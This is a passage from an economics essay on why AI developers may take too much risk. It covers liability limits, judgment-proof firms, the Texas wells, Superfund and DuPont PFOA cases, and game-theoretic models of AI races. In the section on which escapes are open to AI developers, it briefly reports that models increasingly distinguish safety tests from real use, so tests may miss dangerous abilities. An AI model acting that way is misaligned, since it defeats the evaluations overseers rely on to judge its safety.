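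### Five conditions for a tragedy

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, offers a more general test. A situation is a "structural tragedy" if it meets five conditions:

1. Several independent actors decide for themselves.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would prefer universal restraint to universal advantage-seeking.
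5. Nobody can easily enforce an agreement.

These are the conditions of a prisoner's dilemma with many players, plus a reason why the players can't escape it. They don't distinguish a commons from a public good, and Dasdan applies them to both. The examples also include bank runs, which don't seem to meet the third condition. A depositor who is confident that everyone else will leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw, so a bank run is closer to a stag hunt.

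Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five conditions. A developer may capture the market if it moves faster than its competitors, and may go out of business if it moves slower. Everyone would be safer if all developers went slowly, but outsiders can't easily check what a developer is training.

The fourth condition is the hardest to establish, because a developer that expects to win the race might prefer to race. Dasdan replies that a catastrophe would hit the winner too and that nobody knows in advance who will win. Dasdan acknowledges that this reply depends on the risk being large enough to outweigh the winner's gains and on developers taking it into account, and calls the second claim "more tenuous". If developers ignore the danger, there is still a milder tragedy, in which they waste money by duplicating research and bidding up salaries.

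The argument for the fourth condition can also undermine the third. Dasdan suggests that the danger may be so great that even the winner should expect to lose by racing. If so, a developer whose rivals were holding back would do better to hold back too, and racing would no longer be the best choice in every case. The game would be a stag hunt, in which trustworthy promises could be enough to prevent a race. AI development is a prisoner's dilemma only if the risk is large enough to make everyone regret the race but too small to deter a developer who could race alone. Researchers use models of such races to try to work out when that is the case.

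The five conditions also leave out people who make no decisions. If developers all agreed to go as fast as they liked because the risk to themselves was small, the fourth condition would not be met. There would be no tragedy in this sense, but the public could still suffer enormous harm.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues weigh a different label for AI safety, "global public good", in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The case for it is that a company pays for its own safety work while the benefits spread around the world, so companies and countries are tempted to leave the work to others. The label gives governments a reason to fund safety and to act together. A powerful country might gain enough from safety to pay for it alone.

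They also see several drawbacks:

- A handful of companies and countries create most of the danger, and making safety everyone's job could weaken the pressure on them.
- Companies that had to share their safety research might do less of it.
- Poorer countries might have to accept restrictions on a technology that they did little to make dangerous.
- Some safety research also makes models more capable, so countries may prefer to keep it secret.

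The last drawback applies to some kinds of work more than others. Blomquist and colleagues think that incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful output can be separated from capability research. Research on alignment, or on supervising very capable models, is harder to separate.

Even among technological risks that are commons, the best way to spend money on safety varies. A method for proving that a system is safe would benefit everyone once somebody had found it, so it makes sense to concentrate funds on the teams most likely to succeed. One country that allows reckless development could endanger all the others, so money for monitoring may do the most good where oversight is weakest. Shared testing standards improve as more countries contribute to them.

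The label "public good" suits knowledge about safety better than safe conduct. A paper on how to detect deception in a model is a public good. A developer's decision to test its own model for another month is a precaution against harming others, much like a factory filtering its waste. Under Pigou's theory, a government could either subsidize the precaution or tax the harm, and both could lead to the same amount of testing, but the public pays for the subsidy while the developer pays the tax. Treating all of AI safety as a public good makes it easy to overlook the choice between them.

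### Does anybody gain from extinction?

Some critics object that human extinction can't be a tragedy of the commons because nobody gains from causing it. A developer whose AI killed everyone would die too, so even a purely selfish developer should want to prevent it.

The objection would apply equally to Hardin's pasture, where each herdsman gains from adding an animal, not from the ruin that follows. Similarly, a developer might accept some risk of extinction to gain money or fame from launching a powerful AI early. A selfish developer would consider only their own death when weighing that risk.

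Suppose the founder of an AI company would make $1bn by launching now instead of waiting until the system is safer. The founder values their own life at $10bn, a thousand times the $10m figure that Jones took from US agencies. Launching now is then worthwhile for the founder if the risk of extinction is below 10%. Suppose the early launch would also bring the world $10tn in benefits. Eight billion lives at $10m each are worth $80,000tn, so the launch is worthwhile for society only if the risk is below 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. At any risk in between, launching now is worthwhile for the founder but not for society. Valuing each life at $1m instead would raise society's limit only to 0.125%.

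The critics can answer that such a system is built by a large organisation full of people who want to live, not by one person, but this narrows the gap only a little. If a company had 5,000 employees who each valued their life at $10m, a 1% risk would cost them $500m in total, which is less than a millionth of the world's loss. Even this comparison assumes that all the employees have a say in the launch, when in most companies a few executives decide.

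The critics are right about very large risks. A founder who believed that launching carried a 20% risk of extinction would refuse for selfish reasons, unless a rival seemed likely to launch anyway.

They are also partly right about the label, because most of the loss falls outside the industry. Suppose five such founders agreed to count one another's lives as well as their own. They would refuse any launch with a risk above 2%, instead of 10%. The agreement would solve only the commons part of the problem, as with the five firms and their safety measure, because the founders' limit would still be 160 times society's.

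## Do firms take less care when others bear the losses?

Courts, unlike an agreement among rivals, can make a firm pay outsiders for the harm it does them. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for harm it causes even if it wasn't careless, so a factory that ruins a fishery has to compensate the fishers. A firm that expected to pay for all the harm it might cause would spend as much on safety as society would want. In practice, firms can often avoid paying for some of the harm. Studies of oil wells and chemical plants suggest that some firms, mainly small ones and those close to insolvency, take less care when they can avoid paying. DuPont, a rich and respected company, seems to have done the same.

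### How firms escape the bill

Limited liability means the owners of a company can lose the money they put into it but not their other property. People can therefore buy shares in businesses they have no time to supervise. The protection also covers a company that owns another company. A parent company can put a dangerous plant into a subsidiary, collect the profits for years and lose only the subsidiary if the plant poisons a town.

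The limit takes effect in bankruptcy. The court divides whatever the company has left among everyone it owes, and the victims bear any losses their share doesn't cover. Akey and Appel (2020) give three examples in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) claimed pollution cleanup costs of $4.8bn from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6bn from Asarco and $2.1bn from Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims.

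A firm with plenty of money can also avoid paying for the harm it causes. If a leak costs ten million people $100 each, the harm comes to $1bn, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to recover $100. Some harm takes decades to appear, and by then the managers who made the decision may have retired. Victims may also be unable to prove what caused their harm. Suppose a chemical raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 130. Each patient has a 23% chance of being one of the extra 30, so a court that asks whether the chemical more likely than not caused the illness may award nothing to any of them.

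These escapes multiply. For a firm that looks only at money, the threat of having to pay damages costs roughly

q × min(D, A) / (1 + r)^t

today. Here q is the probability that the victims find out, sue and win, D is the damage and A is what the firm owns. The term min(D, A) is the smaller of the two. The payment comes after t years, and r is the yearly return that the firm can earn on its money in the meantime. Take a firm that can afford to pay for $1bn of damage but has only a 20% chance of having to, 30 years from now. With a return of 8%, the threat is worth about $20m today, and the firm would refuse to spend more than that to prevent the whole $1bn of harm.

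### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how much care a firm takes when it owns less than the harm it might cause. Someone with $30,000 who may have to pay $100,000 in damages will act as if the damages were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they own. In the notation used earlier, the socially optimal level of care minimises s + p(s)L. A risk-neutral injurer with assets y, less than L, minimises s + p(s)y instead, and so takes too little care. Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and care rises with wealth.

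The same limit also encourages firms to take up activities that they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100m that considers building a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars of damage. If the plant had a 1% chance of a $5bn accident, the expected harm would be $50m, but the company would count only $1m of it.

In the earlier example of five firms, a disaster costs the firm that causes it $100bn, its rivals $400bn and the public $1,000bn. Suppose that firm is worth $120bn and a new law makes it liable for the whole public loss. The disaster would leave it with only $20bn to pay the victims. A safety measure that cuts the risk by one percentage point was therefore worth $1bn to the firm before the law and is worth $1.2bn after it. The firm still refuses to buy the measure for $3bn, though it would be worth $11bn to the firm if it could pay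 the victims in full.

With the same curve as before for how spending reduces risk, the effect of the law depends on what the firm is worth:

| What the firm is worth | Most that the victims can take | Safety spending | Chance that the firm causes a disaster | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | nothing | $2.3bn | 1% | $15bn |
| $120bn | $20bn | $2.5bn | 0.8% | $12.5bn |
| $300bn | $200bn | $3.4bn | 0.3% | $5bn |
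| $600bn | $500bn | $4.1bn | 0.2% | $2.5bn |
| $1,100bn or more | $1,000bn | $4.7bn | 0.09% | $1.4bn |

Even the richest firm stops short of society's $5.0bn, because the law in this example doesn't make it pay its rivals.

Shavell also considered negligence, under which an injurer pays only for harm that results from taking too little care. A firm that meets the standard owes nothing, whereas under strict liability more care only makes it less likely to owe something. This stronger incentive can persuade firms to take enough care even if they couldn't pay for all the harm. If the courts expected each of the five firms to spend $5.0bn, any firm worth more than about $590bn would comply, but a firm worth $120bn would not. Under strict liability, a firm worth about $590bn would spend only $4.1bn.

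Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* derives the opposite ranking for care that costs money. The five-firm example still favours negligence, but it assumes that courts know exactly how much a firm should spend on safety, which is unlikely with a new technology.

A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to insure itself. If the person with $30,000 bought full insurance against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear. Governments sometimes make insurance compulsory for this reason, as Texas did for its oil industry.

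### Oil and gas wells in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, because an open well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. If the operator goes out of business before plugging the well, it leaves an "orphan" well for somebody else to plug.

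Pollution from a working site can end the same way. In 2007 the city of Midland complained that a disposal well belonging to Heritage Standard, a small Dallas company, had contaminated groundwater the city was keeping for future use. The state regulator ordered the company to clean it up, but the company filed for bankruptcy in 2010. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the clean-up continues more than two decades after the pollution was discovered.

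In 2001 Texas passed a law that required drillers to post a bond or buy insurance against damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Insurers charge more to firms with weak finances or a bad safety record. If small drillers had been taking risks because bankruptcy would limit what they had to pay, the law should have changed their behaviour more than that of large drillers, which could already pay for their damage.

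Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, tested this with the state's records. The rule's timing helped because firms couldn't choose when to comply. It took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it renewed its licence, in a month the regulator had set (Boomhower, *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*).

Small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often after the law, while large drillers showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the results, *Risky business* (2019). Better practices explain only part of the improvement. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Most of this production moved to larger firms with better records, but some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped. The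 law therefore reduced both of Shavell's problems, too little care and too much risky activity.

This is strong evidence, although a count of violations depends partly on how hard inspectors look. HeraldNet's *Oil bust leaves states with massive well cleanup* reports that landowners pressed Texas lawmakers in the early 2000s to make the regulators act on orphan wells. Tougher inspections could have reduced violations even without the insurance rule. But they would presumably have affected large drillers too, and only the small ones changed.

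Texas still has a backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, which Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) calls a record. That can't be right if HeraldNet's figure of more than 25,000 in the early 2000s is correct. The state also has more than 159,000 inactive wells, any of which could become an orphan if its operator failed.

A large company can avoid plugging a well by selling it to a company that might go bankrupt and leave it unplugged. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman show in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells with low revenue are sold especially often and tend to go to firms with lower revenue. After the sale, these wells produce about as much as similar wells that were not sold, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. The data cover California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's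 *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026).

Some of these sales may be innocent, since a small firm may be able to run an old well more cheaply. The wells that companies choose to sell may also differ from the ones they keep. But plugging all 2.1 million abandoned and unplugged wells in the United States would cost between $42bn and $378bn, based on the count and typical costs in the NBER summary.

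### Parent companies and toxic waste

Akey and Appel studied the opposite kind of change, in which a court made it easier for parent companies to escape liability. Superfund, a US law of 1980, makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43m for the worst sites. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator of its subsidiary's plant. In some regions, it counted if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. In others, the parent had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud.

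In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting plant itself. This gave parents new protection in the regions with broad liability rules and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Their main estimates compare plants that had the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so a general change at one company or in the use of one chemical shouldn't distort the results.

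After the ruling, the newly protected plants put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also became 15–17% less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution, such as by modifying equipment. Output and employment didn't change measurably, so higher production doesn't explain the extra waste. Subsidiaries also became more likely to have a credit score that indicates a high risk of late payment.

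The pattern across plants fits Shavell's theory. The increase in pollution came from subsidiaries with weak credit scores, and it was larger where the parent was close to financial distress. Pollution did not increase at plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling. Air and water pollution did not rise significantly either, as expected, since Superfund enforcement concentrates on ground pollution.

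The exact percentages are less certain. Plants report their own emissions, and in nearly 85% of the observations they reported no ground pollution. With so many zeros, an average percentage change is hard to interpret. The evidence for an increase is stronger, because the increase also appears when Akey and Appel measure ground pollution as a share of all emissions.

The 5–9% effect came from removing only one of the public's protections. The subsidiary still had to pay as much as it could, and a separate law still regulated how working plants disposed of waste. The estimate therefore measures the effect of somewhat weaker liability, not how much firms would pollute with no liability at all.

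Not every study finds that weak finances make firms reckless. Akey and Appel cite work by Andrade and Kaplan (1998), Gormley and Matsa (2011) and Gilje (2016) that found evidence against a related idea, that the owners of troubled companies gamble with their lenders' money. One possible reason is that bankruptcy would threaten managers' jobs and reputations even if the owners had little left to lose. Akey and Appel also cite Alberini and Austin (2002), who found fewer environmental accidents under strict liability, so the threat of damages seems to deter firms that can't easily escape it.

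### DuPont's decision in 1984

DuPont could pay for the harm it caused, so its case shows how much a firm can gain from delay and secrecy without the protection of bankruptcy. The company used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to reconstruct a May 1984 meeting of DuPont executives.

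The company had just found PFOA in local tap water. The executives could stop using the chemical, install an incinerator to reduce the pollution, or carry on as before. They carried on, and DuPont went on to more than double its production of PFOA. Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, in 1984 dollars:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using PFOA | about $1,100m |
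| Harm to the health of 70,000 people near the plant | $369m |
| Fines and settlements that DuPont eventually paid | about $100m |
| Cost of building and running the incinerator | $18.8m |

The health estimate covers only six diseases and leaves out environmental damage. Even so, if the incinerator had prevented all the estimated harm, each dollar spent on it would have saved the neighbours almost $20. By any reasonable estimate, the firm underinvested in safety by not buying it.

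Whether the decision was also a mistake for DuPont's shareholders depends on the chance of getting caught. DuPont paid about $1.1bn between 1997 and 2017, but Shapira and Zingales discount each payment by 9.8% for every year after 1984, which leaves about $100m. The largest payment, a $670m settlement in 2017, shrinks to about $31m. At that total, the $18.8m incinerator was worth buying only if the chance of having to pay was at least 19%. If DuPont had faced the same payments immediately, reduced only for inflation of 4.2% a year, a chance of about 5% would have been enough.

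Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have put the chance below 19%. Chemical companies often failed to report what they knew. When the EPA offered a partial amnesty in 1991, they sent in 11,000 reports about chemical risks, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. Victims also caught DuPont only through a series of lucky breaks. Through a family connection, a farming family whose cattle had died found a lawyer who had defended chemical companies. Company emails turned out to be searchable. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical check-ups before they fell ill. The lawyers used settlement money to fund a health study of about 65,000 people, which made it possible to link PFOA to the six diseases.

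If each of these four events had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%. That figure understates the chance of discovery, because DuPont could have been found out in other ways. Any particular route to discovery seems unlikely in hindsight, even if discovery by some route was quite likely.

It is also unclear how much the executives understood. The memo of the 1984 meeting records a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out important facts and that the company's medical and legal departments favoured stopping. DuPont had already moved women away from work with PFOA because it feared birth defects. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued". They seem to have preferred not to know the effects,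 more than to have honestly believed that PFOA was safe.

The law let companies benefit from a lack of evidence about their chemicals' risks. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated chemicals already in use as safe, and the EPA couldn't demand tests without evidence of a substantial risk, which usually had to come from the company itself. The executives also faced little threat to their own careers. By the time the press took an interest, those who had been in charge in the 1980s had died or retired, or they went unmentioned in the coverage.

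Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because a well-established company that cared about its reputation should have been among the least likely to misbehave. The case shows that a firm can profit from refusing a very cheap precaution even when the courts eventually make it pay more than $1bn, though a single case can't show how often companies make such calculations.

### Which escapes are open to AI developers?

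For a large enough disaster, every AI developer is judgment-proof. At $10m per life, the value that Jones used, a pandemic that killed 100 million people would do $1,000tn of harm, far more than any company could pay. After human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim. A developer can lose no more than its business, which it already fears losing, so liability for such harm would add little to its incentive to take care.

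For smaller disasters, the developer's wealth matters. A big technology company could pay for $10bn of damage from a cyberattack, but a start-up that depends on its investors' money probably couldn't. If AI resembles the Texas oil industry, the worst risks may come from small developers, or from large ones that leave risky work to small partners. Even a developer with a high market value might be unable to pay. Much of that value reflects profits that investors expect from future models, and a disaster that led governments to restrict those models could destroy it before the victims collected anything.

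Whether a developer can escape liability also depends on the kind of harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A developer would find it hardest to escape liability for a simple malfunction, such as an AI agent that deletes a company's records. The victim notices at once, the system's logs may show the cause, and the loss is big enough to justify a lawsuit.

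It is harder to hold a developer responsible for malicious use. When a criminal uses a model for fraud, the developer can blame the criminal, and each victim may have lost only a small sum. Bengio and colleagues note that such misuse is well documented but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Responsibility is harder still to establish for systemic risks, which they say include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. These risks may build up slowly and have many causes, so a worker would find it almost impossible to prove that one company's model had ended their career.

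Delay probably protects AI developers less than it protected DuPont. A cyberattack can cause damage within days, while the executives who released the model are still in charge. But developers may benefit from a lack of information just as much as DuPont did. Bengio and colleagues describe evidence on AI risks as "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". They report that models increasingly distinguish safety tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. They also found that most efforts to manage the risks were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

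Bigger damages might not solve this. Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier penalties don't reduce a company's incentive to suppress information and may even increase it. A developer that looks for a danger and finds one creates evidence that a future plaintiff could use. Unless the law also requires testing and disclosure, the threat of damages could lead a developer to test less.

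## Does competition between developers make safety worse?

Rivals share the harm from an accident, but they also compete for customers and for the technical lead, so a developer that spends two extra months testing a model may see a rival release a better one first. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races, and in most of them competition makes a disaster more likely. The models differ on whether it helps to have fewer competitors, whether secrecy is dangerous and whether developers slow down when the danger grows. Most of the numbers in them are assumptions, so the models can be used to show how a race might work but not to measure how dangerous the real one is.

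### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

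A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If all of them choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

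s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Risk therefore rises with the number of teams and with enmity. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous, but it gains as much as before from cutting corners. Risk falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than skipping precautions.

Knowledge changes the teams' choices. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, which is just low enough to make overtaking too risky for the second team. Both formulas again stop at 1. With e = 1 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is:

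| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more knowledge of capabilities usually raise the risk in this model. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Knowing every team's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own, if enmity is low and skill matters little.

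The result about knowledge depends on the extreme assumption that the tiniest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins as well. In their model, rivals who learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut corners on safety. Unless small leads are decisive, the first effect is stronger and knowledge makes the race safer.

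### Does the number of rivals matter?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk of doom rises.

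The model also has a critical number of firms, above which each firm can expect to lose rather than gain by reaching AGI. All of them race anyway. According to Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), they do so because the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part.

A hypothetical example with two firms shows how competition can make safety worse. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, doom costs each firm 100, and the chance of doom is 60% whichever firm wins. A firm certain to win can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. A firm that drops out while its rival continues can expect −0.6 × 100 = −60. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, it can expect 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40. It therefore stays in if its rival does, although both firms would get 0 if both stopped.

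Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses when the number of firms passes the critical number. With only a few firms, the extra money can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of it on safety. A firm can also slow its rivals by committing to caution, if they believe the commitment.

Polborn had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about numbers. In Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make a player's version more powerful, but a catastrophe hits everyone if the loosest version passes an unknown limit. A player who is stricter than the loosest one gives up power without making anyone safer, so all players end up as loose as the most reckless of them wants to be. With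 N players, the pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(N − 1)v / (N(N + v)),

where v is the value of winning divided by the badness of the catastrophe. If v is 0.1, this comes to 0.024 for two players and 0.016 for five. A third or fourth rival makes it less likely that a little extra power will decide who wins, so two players are the worst case. But if v is 10, the pressure rises from 0.42 to 0.53. As Polborn notes, the result depends on the prize being small compared with the catastrophe. Three players are worse than two whenever v is above 1.

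The two models differ mainly in who can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can, so a team in a crowded race has little reason to take precautions. In Polborn's model, any player can, so even a player who expects to lose the race still fears causing one. Polborn's assumption seems closer to AI, since a developer in fourth place could also lose control of a dangerous model.

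### The prize and the rivals' loss

Competing developers have two reasons to go too fast. Each ignores the harm an accident would do to its rivals, and each hopes to take the prize from them. Gan (2026) tries to separate the two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three labs as they go from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. Each lab chooses how much of its compute goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three.

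A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard, a measure of accumulated danger, by enough. If the N labs followed a common rule, they would accept the month whenever it lowered the hazard by at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A lab deciding alone demands

Nr + k(N − 1)z.

Here k measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and z is the prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake. With Gan's numbers, the common rule requires 0.25% a month and a racing lab requires 8.3%. Ignoring the rivals' loss accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the difference, and the prize accounts for 7.5.

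| Three labs | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts its rivals' loss from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing either reason slows the labs greatly, because each makes the other worse. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same prize. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed second. The average is about 65%, or 44% when Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The rivals' loss, which is the commons part of the problem, accounts for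 the rest.

These shares partly reflect how Gan set up the model. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the racing labs would spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and the prize therefore accounts for whatever impatience and the rivals' loss do not. Labs might race just as fast for a smaller prize if they thought the danger was small. The common rule also leaves out the public loss, and labs following it would still accept a 6% chance of catastrophe.

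Gan also finds that safety requirements can lead labs to race faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If a rule raised the share of compute each lab uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as possible), and its capability A is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A firm's capability therefore grows faster than the threshold at full speed and at the same rate as the threshold at speed g.

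Firm i, whose rival is firm j, earns profits at the rate

e^(αA_i − βA_j), with α > β > 0.

Its profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, but both firms earn more if they advance together. Let d be the distance of the more capable firm above the safety threshold. The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, is

λ(d) = 0 if d ≤ 0, and λ₀ + φ(d) if d > 0.

There is no danger at or below the threshold. Crossing it may immediately raise the hazard by λ₀. The hazard also includes φ(d), which never falls as the distance d above the threshold grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

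The simplest case has the same hazard λ at any distance above the threshold. Per dollar of current profit, racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) to each of two level firms that start at the threshold, where r is their discount rate. Keeping pace with safety forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Both firms therefore prefer to keep pace if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

A second cutoff determines whether a firm would slow down even against a rival that always races. If a firm that is slightly ahead slows to speed g, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up, so it does better by slowing down if λ > (1 − g)α.

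To put numbers on this, let α be 0.6, β 0.4 and g 0.5, with time in years:

| Hazard rate | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 10% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 10–30% a year | Either racing or keeping pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | above 30% a year | Keeping pace, but not racing regardless |

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as it is under the rising one. The middle region resembles a stag hunt, because both firms would rather keep pace with safety but neither wants to do it alone. Even under the strategy that sustains restraint, the firms keep racing if safety has fallen too far behind, because they would lose too much growth by waiting for it to catch up.

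The firms in this model care only about their own profits and face no lawsuits. If the danger is great enough, the risk of losing all future profits can by itself make them hold back. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted harm to other people.

The same assumption explains why small dangers don't stop the firms from racing. In the example, at a hazard of 5% a year, racing adds 10 percentage points a year to the growth of both firms' profits, so both prefer it. They wouldn't sign even an enforceable agreement to slow down, although the public might think a 5% yearly risk intolerable.

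Faster safety progress helps in this model. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 4% and 12% a year, so restraint would become possible at lower levels of danger. In Gan's model, by contrast, more safety work encourages labs to race. The results seem to differ because only Fudenberg and Koh's firms can grow without any risk. They can do so as long as they stay below the threshold, so restraint becomes more profitable when the threshold moves faster. Gan's labs never reach a safe speed, and more safety work makes going fast less dangerous.

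### What rivals can see

Developers often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that has promised to keep pace can race in secret for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival eventually finds out and starts racing too, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead.

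The lag matters only when the hazard is between two cutoffs, where restraint lasts only if the lag is short enough. Below the lower cutoff, firms race even with no lag, and above the upper one, they can sustain restraint however long the lag is. With the numbers in the example and a discount rate of 25% a year, the longest lag that allows restraint is about eight months at a hazard of 12% a year and about three and a half years at 20%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

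An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds doubts about the rival's motives. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects the other may be a "crazy" type that would never stop. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. When trust is high, a firm will stop first, expecting a rational rival to follow.

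Better monitoring can make safety worse at first, and improve it only once news travels fast enough. In one of the paper's illustrations, the hazard is very high (100% a year if time is measured in years) and a firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 years on average to reach the rival, two rational firms can agree to stop on the same day. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, that plan fails because the wait for proof that the other firm has stopped is now short enough to be tempting, so each waits for the other and neither stops. If the news takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

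Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh mostly found that it helps. They describe different kinds of knowledge. A developer that learns a rival is close behind may cut corners out of fear, but if it learns that a rival has slowed down, it can more safely slow down too. In principle, an inspector could confirm that a developer had paused without revealing how good its models were.

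Gan considers a case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research makes every lab's models more dangerous, including its own, so labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But real labs publish late and keep some findings private. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would have access to the published findings.

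### When is the race a stag hunt?

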